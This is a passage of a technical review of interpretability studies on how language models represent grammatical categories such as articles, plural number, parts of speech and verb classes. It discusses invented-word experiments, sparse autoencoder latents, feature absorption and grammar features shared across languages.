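The classifier's weights define a direction in embedding space. After Kim and Lee removed this direction from every embedding, neither a new linear classifier nor a small neural network could separate the two groups better than chance. The embeddings therefore seem to encode the distinction in a single direction.

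This result rules out spelling but not memorisation. The models have read "an hour" many times, and the position of "hour" along the direction may simply record which article it takes. Nearly nine thousand such records would still be a list. Kim and Lee therefore also tested tokens that the models had never seen, which they built in three steps. They first drew a random embedding $z$ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of real tokens. They then removed its component along the direction $d$, which has length one, and added back an amount $\alpha$ of their choice:

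$$\tilde z = z - (z \cdot d)\,d, \qquad z(\alpha) = \tilde z + \alpha\, d$$

For example, suppose that embeddings have two numbers, $d$ is (0.6, 0.8), and real tokens average −1 along $d$ if they take "a" and 3 if they take "an". If the random embedding is (2, 1), its component along $d$ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $d$. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives (0.2, −1.4), and setting it to 3 gives (2.6, 1.8). These two invented tokens differ only along $d$.

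Kim and Lee made 500 such embeddings and gave each one 30 values of $\alpha$. They put each token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", had the models translate it, and measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw". The Chinese sentence gives no hint about which article to use. The models chose "a" for almost all the invented tokens when $\alpha$ was at the average for "a" words, and "an" for most of them when it was at the average for "an" words. The preference for "a" was stronger, perhaps because "a" is much more common in English.

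The 500 embeddings were random in every other respect, so this is good evidence that the direction affects the article regardless of the token's other properties. Resemblance to one particular word can't explain the effect, because the invented tokens were much less similar to their nearest real token than a real token usually is to its nearest neighbor. In similar experiments on Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, shifting invented tokens along a direction also changed the form that models chose.

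However, Kim and Lee chose $\alpha$ themselves. An English speaker who hears "ulp" for the first time can tell that it begins with a vowel and says "an ulp". The experiment tests only the second step, from the token's position along $d$ to the choice of article. It doesn't show that a model would put a new word in the right position.

Kim and Lee call the behaviour rule-like but say they do not claim the model applies a symbolic rule. Such a rule would be defined for a class of words and apply to every member in the same way. A weighted sum that makes "an" more probable as $\alpha$ rises could produce the same choices without dividing words into two classes.

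Kim and Lee also used the invented tokens to ask the models directly whether a noun began with a consonant or vowel sound. Changing $\alpha$ had a much weaker and less consistent effect on these answers than on the choice of article. They conclude that models use separate information to choose an article and to answer questions about sound.

The result also casts doubt on the label "begins with a vowel sound". Kim and Lee took their labels from the articles in Wikipedia, not from a pronouncing dictionary, so "takes 'an'" describes the direction at least as well. The two labels agree on nearly every English word, but only "begins with a vowel sound" gives a reason to expect the direction to affect answers about sound. But models this small may be bad at questions about sound in general, so it would help to know whether they answer correctly for "apple" and "banana".

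### Nouns that a model learns from pictures

Sentences that teach a model a new noun often reveal whether it is singular or plural through words such as "are" or "these". If the model then writes "are" after the noun, it may only be repeating what it has just seen. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoided this problem by using pictures. They worked with the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which takes both images and text as input.

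The researchers added two new tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for a single imaginary creature and one for several, here called "wug" and "wugs". The model received no spelling for either, so it could not identify the plural from a final -s. The training pictures showed one or two creatures, with captions such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs". Each word had 15 captions, and the two sets differed only in the new word. For comparison, they also taught the words through text alone, with phrases such as "One wug" and "Several wugs".

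Studdiford and Misra trained only the two new embeddings and left the rest of the model unchanged. Both embeddings started near the average of the embeddings for 28 singular nouns and their 28 plurals, so neither was initially more singular or plural. Anything the model then did with the new words' grammatical number had to come from what it had already learned about other words.

The test sentences had zero to three nouns between the subject and the verb, all with the opposite grammatical number to the subject, as in "The small wug near the tables". The model passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. The test used 700 sentence pairs for each count of intervening nouns, and 50 random starts. Both models stayed above chance at every count, though accuracy fell as intervening nouns were added and was always lower than for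 real nouns. For words learned from pictures, the smaller model averaged 74.4%, compared with 67.4% with pictures of a different creature and 69.5% with pink blobs.

Studdiford and Misra also measured how the new embeddings moved during training. They averaged the embeddings of 500 real singular nouns to get $v_{\text{sg}}$ and those of their plurals to get $v_{\text{pl}}$. The position of an embedding $e$ along the line from plural to singular is then

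$$p(e) = e \cdot \frac{v_{\text{sg}} - v_{\text{pl}}}{\lVert v_{\text{sg}} - v_{\text{pl}} \rVert}$$

A positive change in $p$ is a move towards the singular nouns, and a negative change is a move towards the plural ones. These are the average changes in the smaller model:

| How the model learned the words | "wug" | "wugs" |
|---|---|---|
| From text | +0.088 | −0.051 |
| From pictures | +0.164 | −0.118 |

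All four changes have the expected sign and are larger for pictures than for text. The model had apparently linked pictures of several creatures to the same direction that separates "dogs" from "dog".

Before adding the new words, Studdiford and Misra used four methods to find states in the models that affect verb agreement with real nouns. One method learned a single direction for swapping number between sentences. The others used the difference between average activations, the weights of a probe, and individual units with a large estimated effect. Applying the same interventions to sentences with the new words generally also shifted the odds towards the other verb form. Across both models, the researchers found no significant difference between words learned from pictures and words learned from text.

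This nearly meets the test for implementing a category, which requires a state found with a simple map to work on new nouns. The map could not have been fitted to these nouns, because they didn't exist yet. But the experiments measured the interventions' effect only on the verb. A check on the smaller model gives a little evidence about other constructions. The model completed sentences such as "Yesterday I fed one wug. Today I fed three hungry", and in seven of eight pairs of prompts it wrote "wug" or "wugs" as the number word required. In the other pair, it wrote "wug" after "one more" but ended the sentence after "four more", which is also acceptable English.

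Pictures also can't separate grammatical number from the number of things a word refers to. A model that chose "are" whenever a word referred to several things would pass, but it would get "scissors" wrong. A harder version of the experiment would teach a noun that, like "scissors", is grammatically plural but names a single object.

### Verbs without a familiar meaning

Wilson and Frank tried to remove clues from meaning. An English speaker who reads "It blorked that" learns almost nothing about what "blork" means, but can still conclude that "That was blorked by it" is a possible sentence. This conclusion depends only on "blork" being a verb with a direct object.

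Wilson and Frank had people drag nouns into the blanks of sentences such as "The ... has always blorked the ...". Feedback on twelve active sentences taught participants which four nouns could be the subject and which four could be the object. Participants then filled in new sentences without feedback, including passives such as "The ... has always been blorked by the ...". Wilson and Frank also trained six small language models on the same active sentences and tested whether the models gave the nouns higher probability in the right places.

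In the first experiment, the invented verb "blork" described something white things do to red things, a restriction no English verb has. People did about as well with passives as with actives, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference. Every model did worse with passives. The same happened when buildings blorked vehicles, although a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter" fit that description. The models succeeded only when the nouns allowed a meaning close to an existing verb's. In the third experiment, for instance, people blorked drinks, which suggests "drink" or "sip".

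Wilson and Frank conclude that the models' knowledge of syntax is tied to particular words and their meanings in a way that people's is not. This result helps balance that of the picture experiment, in which the meaning of the new words always indicated the right answer. But the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and the training may have hurt the models' performance. A model that sees only active sentences may learn that white things come before red things, which is the wrong order for a passive.

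Speakers also know where not to extend a pattern. They say "the sleepy child" but avoid "the asleep child". *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* used invented words to test whether models extend patterns and whether they know where to stop. It found that models can make sense of new combinations but do not learn to avoid the ones speakers avoid. A category that applies too widely doesn't match the linguist's category either.

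### Rules and analogies

A model that handles a new word correctly may have applied something like a rule to the word's whole class, or it may have compared the word with similar ones it has stored. Both methods give the same answer for very regular patterns, so Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, chose a pattern that is regular for some words and variable for others. English speakers turn adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "sensitivity" and "attractiveness".

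Hofmann and colleagues studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and publicly available training text. They invented 50 adjectives, such as "tegornable" and "cormasive", for each of the four endings, and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them appeared in that text. They then compared GPT-J's choices with the predictions of two much simpler models fitted to real pairs of words from the same text.

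One model, by Albright and Hayes, has many rules and applies the most reliable one that fits the new word. The other stores examples. It compares a new adjective with every stored adjective that takes "-ity" and every one that takes "-ness", and picks the ending with the greater total similarity. Each model had two versions, one counting each different word once and the other counting every occurrence. The table gives the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each version predicted.

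| Ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Examples, each word once | Examples, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the predictions can differ. The rule model has a reliable rule that words in "-tive" take "-ity". Among adjectives in "-lative", 88 have a noun in "-ity" and 27 have one in "-ness", so storing each word once also favours "-ity". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" 26 times, so counting every occurrence favours "-ness", which GPT-J also preferred.

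Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not form these nouns by rule, but the comparison supports this less firmly than they suggest. The best model predicts only about 70% of the variable choices, and guessing would get half right. For "-ive", its lead over the rule model that counts every occurrence is not statistically significant. The version of it that stores each word once does worse than both rule models on both variable endings. The clearest result in the table is that GPT-J is sensitive to how often it has seen particular words.

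Hofmann and colleagues then tested whether GPT-J might use rules for the regular endings and analogy for the others, much as the words-and-rules account proposes for people. They took nouns that occur in the training text with only "-ity" or only "-ness", such as a noun in "-ishness" with no "-ishity" counterpart. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference in log probability between the form it had seen and the one it had not. They reasoned that if a rule produced a noun, the noun's frequency should not affect this confidence. But for all ten adjective endings in this test, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred more than 100 times than about those with ten or fewer occurrences. The effect was smaller for the more regular endings.

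This argument has the same weakness as the argument from surface frequency in people, who may store a form and still be composing it. A language model learns to give higher probability to text it has seen often, so it will show frequency effects whether or not it has also learned a general pattern. Studdiford and Misra make this point about number agreement, where models do better on frequent words but can also extend agreement to new ones. The frequency effects therefore count against a system that handles regular forms by rules alone, but not against one that has a category and also remembers individual words.

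GPT-J also differed from people. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The model that stores each word once matched their majority choices best, at 76% for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J matched 63% and 50%, and the larger GPT-4 only 44% and 40%. People seem to rely on how many different words follow a pattern, while these two models seem to rely on how often the words occur. But the speakers' choices varied, and 22 people is a small sample.

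A model that breaks a rule may still generalise as people do. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people often depart from rules, so researchers have put too much weight on tests that reward models for following them. This seems right for the choice between "-ity" and "-ness", where there may be no rule, but it is less convincing for "a" and "an" or for subject-verb agreement, where speakers are very consistent.

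The difference between rule and analogy also becomes less clear inside a network. An analogy depends on which similarities count. If every similarity counts, "rospital" behaves like "hospital" and "sungus" like "fungus". If only position along one direction counts, all words at the same position behave alike, as they would under a rule. The useful question is therefore how much a word's other properties matter once that position is fixed. Judging by Kim and Lee's 500 random tokens, those properties seem to matter little for the choice of article, but GPT-J's choice between "-ity" and "-ness" appears to depend on them a good deal.

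### The Spanish L-shaped pattern

Plural nouns share a meaning, and nearly all words that take "an" share a type of sound. Spanish verbs are a harder case. "Poner" ("put") has two stems in the present tense, "pon-" and "pong-". The indicative is the ordinary mood for statements, while speakers use the subjunctive for wishes and doubts, among other things.

| | Indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
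| I | **pong**o | **pong**a |
| you (singular) | pones | **pong**as |
| he or she | pone | **pong**a |
| we | ponemos | **pong**amos |
| you (plural) | ponéis | **pong**áis |
| they | ponen | **pong**an |

In a conjugation table, the forms with "pong-" make a shape like an L on its side. About 7% of Spanish verbs follow this pattern. "I put" and the whole subjunctive seem to share no meaning, sound or syntactic role that "you put" lacks, so a learner can discover the class only by noticing that the same forms share a stem across many verbs.

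Linguists disagree about whether speakers notice the L-shaped pattern. In 2015, Andrew Nevins and colleagues gave 107 Spanish speakers two forms of an invented verb, such as "lluso" for "I" and "llutes" for "you", and asked for a third, such as the subjunctive for "you". Under the L-shaped pattern, the third form has the stem of "lluso", giving "llusas". Only 33% of the responses used that stem. In a later Italian study, about 60% of speakers preferred the L-shaped form, but they only had to choose between two forms, and the pattern may be more productive in Italian.

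Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, gave the Spanish task to small transformers. These models learn to produce a verb form from two other forms of the same verb and a set of grammatical tags. They never read sentences, so they are not language models in the usual sense. The researchers trained twelve models with each of three proportions of L-shaped verbs (10%, 50% and 90%). The 10% proportion is closest to real Spanish.

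The models used the L-shaped stem in 49%, 44% and 43% of their responses respectively, compared with 33% for people. People gave nearly two regular responses for every L-shaped one, while the models trained on 90% leaned towards L-shaped responses. The models trained on 10% and 50% showed almost no preference overall, but they were more likely to use the L-shaped stem if the invented verb resembled a real L-shaped verb. People showed no reliable effect of this kind, although there were far fewer human responses to analyse.

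Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues conclude that the pattern can be learned from the verb forms alone. These figures are weak evidence for that, because each question supplied two stems, only one of which fitted the pattern. A model that picked a stem at random would also use the L-shaped one about half the time.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026), helps explain the averages. It compared five transformer designs. Two treated the grammatical tags as part of the letter sequence, so each tag had a position. The other three gave all tags the same position, since "first person, singular" means the same as "singular, first person". On real verbs missing from the training data, these three grouped the forms in the L-shaped pattern even when only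 10% of the training verbs followed it.

Invented verbs gave a different picture. These are the percentages of responses with the L-shaped stem, for models trained on 10% L-shaped verbs:

| | Subjunctive forms | "I" form of the indicative |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27–29% | 37% |
| Two designs with tags in sequence | 47–50% | 47–50% |
| Three designs with tags in one position | 79–88% | 0–4% |

The first two designs treated all the forms alike, which again looks like a random choice between the two stems. The other three extended the L-shaped stem to the subjunctive but almost always used the regular stem for the "I" form. They therefore followed the familiar distinction between subjunctive and indicative instead of the L-shaped category. People slightly favored the L-shaped pattern. An analyst who had tested only real verbs would have concluded that these models had learned the L-shaped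 class.

The invented verbs may have made the task unfairly hard, however. They alternate between consonants that do not alternate in real Spanish verbs, such as "s" and "t", so a model could have learned the L-shaped pattern and still fail to recognise it in "lluso" and "llutes". The Italian study makes the same objection to the results from Spanish speakers. An invented verb with a real alternation, such as "tolgo" and "toles", would avoid the problem. But a model could then get the right answer by analogy with "salgo" and "sales", from the verb "salir", and the unfamiliar consonants were meant to prevent such analogies.

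## Whether a category corresponds to one feature or many

A plural feature would be easiest to recognise if one latent were active on every plural noun and on nothing else. But a group of latents might cover the plural nouns between them, with one active on plural nouns for people, such as "children", another on those for animals, such as "dogs", and another on those for objects, such as "tables". Or there might be a latent for the word "dogs", another for the word "children" and so on, none of which has anything to do with number. An analyst who collects enough of these word-specific latents will still find at least one active on nearly every plural noun in a text.

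A group and a patchwork can look identical on the text the analyst used to choose the latents, but they differ on other words. If a model has learned "wugs" as a plural, a group should contain a latent that is active on it, while a patchwork assembled from older words should not. This test doesn't work for determiners such as "the" and "that", because English rarely gains new ones. An analyst can instead use words with more than one function. "That" is a determiner in "that dog" but not in "I know that she left", and a latent for the word "that" would be active in both.

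### Seventeen parts of speech

The dense latents that Sun and colleagues linked to part of speech might be cases where a single latent corresponds to a category. On about 200,000 tokens of English, they measured how well a token's category predicts whether a latent is active, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many dense latents in early layers scored about 0.8 for a broad class of "meaningful words". Whether a token was a noun also predicted their activity well, but whether it was a verb predicted it less well. These latents therefore fit a class wider than any single part of speech, and fit that class only approximately.

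In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues looked for all 17 parts of speech in the Universal Dependencies scheme, including punctuation and symbols. They used an SAE with 131,072 latents on layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, close to the output, and ran the model on an annotated collection of English texts with about 250,000 words and punctuation marks. When the model split a word into pieces, they used the activation at the first piece.

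For each category, they trained a classifier to separate its words from all others, with a penalty that set most latents' weights to zero. They ranked the latents with positive weights and asked how many they needed. The coverage of the top $k$ latents for category $c$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\text{words of category } c \text{ on which at least one of the } k \text{ latents is active}}{\text{all words of category } c}$$

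The group for a category consists of the top latents in its ranking, as many as are needed to reach a coverage of 0.95. For example, suppose a text has 100 determiners, of which 50 are "the", 30 are "a", 15 are "this" and 5 are something else. Three latents, each active on a different one of these three words and nothing else, would have a coverage of 0.95. A group can therefore have high coverage even if each of its latents tracks a single word rather than the whole category.

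All 17 groups together contain 498 latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. Bondielli and colleagues then measured how far the groups overlap in use, on texts they had set aside. They defined $M_{c,c'}$ as the share of words of category $c$ on which at least one latent from the group for $c'$ is active. The distinctiveness of a category is

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

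These are the results for seven of the categories. The group sizes follow from percentages that Bondielli and colleagues report.

| Category | Latents in the group | Coverage on new texts | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunctions ("and") | 4 | 97.6% | 0.26 |
| Determiners | 11 | 97.7% | 0.35 |
| Prepositions | 16 | 98.1% | 0.35 |
| Nouns | 34 | 94.9% | 0.34 |
| Verbs | 52 | 95.2% | 0.30 |
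| Adjectives | 81 | 94.4% | 0.31 |
| Interjections ("well") | 38 | 92.4% | 0.09 |

The mean distinctiveness over all 17 categories is 0.27. If every group were active equally often on every category, it would be 1/17, or 0.06, which is a low baseline. For nouns, dividing 0.949 by 0.336 gives 2.8, so a noun activates 2.8 of the 17 groups on average, at least 1.8 of which belong to other categories. An interjection activates about ten on average.

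Bondielli and colleagues' distinctiveness score depends on how many other groups of latents are active on a category's words, not on how often the category's own group is active on other words. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that a category's latents are active only on its own words, although the paper describes it that way. If the noun group were active on every word, and every other group were active only on its own category, nouns would still have a distinctiveness of 1, because no other group would be active on nouns.

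### Categories or familiar words

To test whether the 498 latents are enough to tell the categories apart, Bondielli and colleagues trained a single classifier on them to choose among all 17. The table compares it with classifiers trained on other inputs. Macro-F1 combines precision (the share of words given a label that belong in that category) with recall (the share of words in a category that get its label), and counts rare categories as much as common ones.

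| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Token embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| All SAE latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The 498 latents | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| The 498 latents, half of them replaced at random | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| The 498 latents, all replaced at random | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| All SAE latents, with a random label for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |

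The paper's text gives the macro-F1 for all SAE latents as 0.97, but its table gives 0.78. The table is almost certainly right, because the text also reports a gap of 34 to 37 points between the real and random labels, and 37 points above 0.42 is 0.79. The "0.97" looks like 0.79 with its digits reversed.

The 498 latents, 0.4% of the full dictionary, preserve nearly all of its accuracy. They also do far better than randomly chosen latents, but that is a weak baseline because a random latent is inactive on almost every word.

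Embeddings don't depend on context, so a classifier given only embeddings can't distinguish the noun in "the drink" from the verb in "to drink". It still did as well as the classifier given all the SAE latents from layer 30, so most of the score requires no information about context. The embedding classifier may have memorised a list of words, or it may have used similarities between the embeddings of nouns.

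The random labels, a control like the one Li and Subramani used, show how accurate the classifier could be just by memorising words. It was right 54% of the time with random labels and 88% of the time with the real ones. This difference is good evidence that words of the same category have something in common. But Bondielli and colleagues' conclusion that lexical identity plays "a minor role" seems too strong, because recognising words is enough to label more than half of a text.

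The held-out texts also can't show whether a category corresponds to one feature or many, because Bondielli and colleagues split their data by text, not by word. Most words in the held-out texts will have appeared in the rest of the data too, so a set of features that each respond to particular words would still do well on them.

The size of the group is more informative for nouns. The training texts contain about 29,000 noun tokens, and 34 latents cover 95% of them. If each latent were active on only one word, 34 latents could not cover nearly that share of the nouns in ordinary English, so at least some must respond to many different nouns. The same reasoning doesn't help with the 11 latents for determiners or the four for coordinating conjunctions, because these categories have so few common members. Bondielli and colleagues make the same point and warn against reading the small groups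 as a sign of greater abstraction.

A small group can also have high coverage because it is active on almost anything. Bondielli and colleagues tested this with short artificial sentences such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk", using 160 nouns and 20 verbs. A word's own group was active 94% of the time, but precision averaged 19%. Roughly five groups were active on each word, and at most one of them was right.

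The groups include wrong words partly because some latents respond to the first token of a sentence, whatever it is. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of a sentence beginning with "I", these latents were active on "1" instead. First words make up a large share of such short sentences, so precision may be better in ordinary text. Even so, the groups are much better at including the right words than at excluding the wrong ones. The noun latents are more than a collection of single-word detectors, but they also respond to words that aren't nouns.

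### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents for a category also depends on the SAE. A latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe one latent in Gemma-2-2B that was active on tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another that was active on tokens beginning with a capital "L". This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because an analyst can find both latents and see what they share.

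Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that begin with "s" but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a probe could read its first letter from the activation. A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S".

When Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for the word "short", the model became much less likely to give the right first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the latent's "starts with S" component, so the latent had absorbed the information about the letter.

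The penalty on active latents causes this. Suppose that being plural adds (1, 0) to an activation and being the word "children" adds (0, 1), so the activation for "children" is (1, 1). A dictionary with a latent for each would reconstruct it with two values of 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) and value 1.41 gives the same reconstruction at a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. "Children" is always plural, so combining the two loses nothing. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the plural latent is active on most plurals but inactive on "children".

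Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another, and found it in all of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption is likely to affect grammatical categories, since the words in each category always or nearly always belong to it.

Absorption also makes it harder to tell a group from a patchwork. Separate latents for "children", "men" and "people" might all contain the same plural component, which the model could use as a single direction. The patchwork would then exist only in the SAE's dictionary, and an analyst who saw the separate latents might wrongly conclude that the model has no general plural feature. To check, the analyst could remove the shared component from each latent and see whether the latent's effect on the verb disappears, as Chanin and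 colleagues did for spelling.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes more systematically. They took eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other latents made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed the overlapping latents from the smaller dictionary.

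Larger dictionaries add missing details, but some of their latents also combine several latents from a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of one dictionary's 49,152 latents, treating each direction as an activation. The second SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". These parts resembled the latents of a small SAE trained in the usual way. They left almost half of the variation in the directions unexplained, so the decomposition is approximate.

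Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic units, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task. A count such as "34 latents for nouns" therefore depends on the dictionary as well as on Llama. Bondielli and colleagues used one SAE per layer, and their counts also changed between layers. The noun group had 12 latents at layer 2 and 34 at layer 30, while the preposition group shrank from 71 to 16. The unit for human plurals that Solinsky and Pakhomov found may be one part of a plural latent that has split, and a smaller dictionary might have contained the whole latent.

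### Latents shared across languages

One latent can also represent the same category in several languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, using Llama-3-8B, which was trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish, Vietnamese and many European languages.

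Brinkmann and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model. For each language and each grammatical value, such as plural number or past tense, they also trained a probe on the summed activations of annotated sentences. They then estimated how much each latent affected the probe's answer and kept the 32 most influential. To compare two languages, they divided the number of latents in both languages' top 32 by the number in at least one.

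The overlap reached 50%, which for two sets of 32 means about 21 shared latents. One latent in Llama was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages with gender marking. Overlap between different grammatical values was much lower, at 13.9% on average, but singular and masculine had 40.6% in common. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that languages often mark these two together, as French does in "il" ("he"). A latent may therefore correspond to a combination of values that linguists treat separately.

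To test whether the shared latents matter, Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every latent that was influential in at least two languages. The average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%, so a small number of latents provides most of the information the probes use. But the experiment changed only the input to the probes, so it didn't test the model's own use of grammar.

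In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues changed what the model wrote by raising a single latent while it translated sentences among English, French, German and Turkish. Raising a latent for past tense, for example, could turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. Raising one latent was often enough to change the intended value, and it rarely changed other grammatical values, but for some values one latent was often not enough. The researchers had to tune the strength for particular languages, usually to levels outside the latent's normal range, and the model sometimes wrote nonsense.

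These results are good evidence that the models don't have a wholly separate representation of the plural for every language. How much the languages share is less certain. The SAEs were trained mostly on English text, so a latent for, say, Turkish plurals alone would have done little to reduce their training loss. Latents that also activate on English may therefore be overrepresented.

Researchers who look for differences between languages also find them. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, selected neurons and latents that were active mainly on one language. When they rewrote the same Hindi sentences in the Latin alphabet, a largely different set was active. This doesn't contradict Brinkmann and colleagues, because units selected for telling languages apart would be expected to respond to script. But it makes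 a latent that is active on plurals in both Hindi and English more impressive, since the two languages use different scripts.

### Shared grammar or shared meaning

A latent that is active on "dogs" and its French translation "chiens" could represent plural number or the idea of several animals. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a "plural noun detector" that was active in six languages. The examples are "players" and the words for "users" in Portuguese, "the people" in Arabic and "ladies" in Hindi. All four refer to several people, so the label "group of people" would fit them equally well.

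Brinkmann and colleagues' translation sentences have the same problem. The number sentences contrast "the scientist" with "the scientists", which differ in meaning as well as grammar. The gender sentences follow people's names with "he" or "she", or the French and German equivalents. A latent for whether someone is male or female would pass a test on these sentences without representing grammatical gender, which also makes the French word for "table" feminine and the German one masculine.

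Words whose grammatical number differs between languages would help distinguish the two explanations. "Scissors" is plural in English, but German "Schere" is singular when it refers to one pair. A latent for the meaning should respond the same way to both words, whereas a latent for grammatical number should be active only on "scissors".

Some recent experiments come closer to separating grammar from meaning. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads instead of latents. They gave models prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb walk in present tense: she", adapted for 29 languages. They took one head's output from a prompt with "she", inserted it into a prompt with "I", and measured how much this favoured the verb form for "she". They repeated this for every head to map the important ones in each language.

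The maps for languages whose verbs change with the subject resembled one another more than they resembled those for languages like Chinese, whose verbs don't change. English fell in between. It was more like the languages with agreement when the change of subject required a different verb form, as between "I walk" and "she walks", than when the verb stayed the same, as between "I walk" and "you walk". Shared meaning alone would not explain this pattern, because "I" and "you" differ in meaning just as "I" and "she" do.

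The difference could also be due to noise. When both prompts call for the same verb, there is little for a head's inserted output to correct, so the resulting map may be mostly noise. Two noisy maps would not resemble each other even if the models processed the subjects in the same way. Gidi and colleagues get their clearest results when they compare only languages with agreement. That comparison avoids this problem but no longer contrasts grammar with meaning.

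Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for a single direction instead of a set of latents, partly because SAE results vary between training runs. They learned a direction in one language by swapping values along it between sentence openings such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", so that "is" and "are" also swapped. They then used that direction in other languages. Across four models and up to 15 languages, it had a larger effect on agreement than on control sentences with unrelated words in place of the verb. The same was true for pronouns that agree with names and for questions such as "what she saw".

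The direction worked better between languages with similar syntax. Boguraev and colleagues argue that this would not happen if the direction only linked translations of the same words. Their argument has some merit, but they also found that languages with similar syntax tend to share more tokens and related words, which could explain part of the pattern.

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) cites evidence that information about gender transfers better between languages with similar gender systems, and that family relationships matter less. Its gender directions come from Spanish and French, which both divide nouns into masculine and feminine, so they may reflect this particular system rather than gender in general. Similarly, a direction for number that works for both English and Arabic need not represent the same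 set of values in each, because Arabic has a dual for exactly two things in addition to a singular and a plural.

Models trained on different languages could have similar features because those languages describe the same world. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose matching latents across models that each learned only one language, which would rule out shared vocabulary as an explanation. But they plan to match latents by their activity on translated sentences, so a match could reflect shared meaning rather than a shared grammatical category.

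There is good evidence that models share features across languages, but only suggestive evidence that the shared features are grammatical. In Haspelmath's terms, a latent for "more than one" would match a comparative concept, and could be useful in every language without matching any language's plural.

### Whether a distributed category is still a category

If nouns correspond to a few dozen overlapping latents in one dictionary and a different number in another, the model might have no category of nouns. The groups of latents come from classifiers that Bondielli and colleagues trained on linguists' labels. If the labels had marked some other collection of words, the same procedure would have returned latents for that collection, and the result with random labels suggests that it would have had some success. The model may use only narrower classes, such as words for people or words that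 follow "the". In that case, "noun" would be an analyst's name for a list of words, and nothing in the model would depend on exactly which words the list included.

But linguists' categories aren't simple either. Linguists identify English adjectives by several tests, and "main" passes only some of them, so it would be strange to require a single latent for the class. A network can also implement a category with several units. In the toy network for "is", "are", "was" and "were", number depended on the combination of two neurons. Absorption is another reason not to count latents, since a dictionary can split a direction that the model uses as a whole.

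The second argument seems stronger, but it shows only that a distributed category is possible. A particular group of latents forms such a category only if its members are interchangeable. For plural nouns, if the latent for several people is replaced with the latent for several objects, the model should still predict "are", and replacing either with a singular latent should change the prediction to "is". If the latents had unrelated effects on the verb, the category would exist only in the analyst's description.

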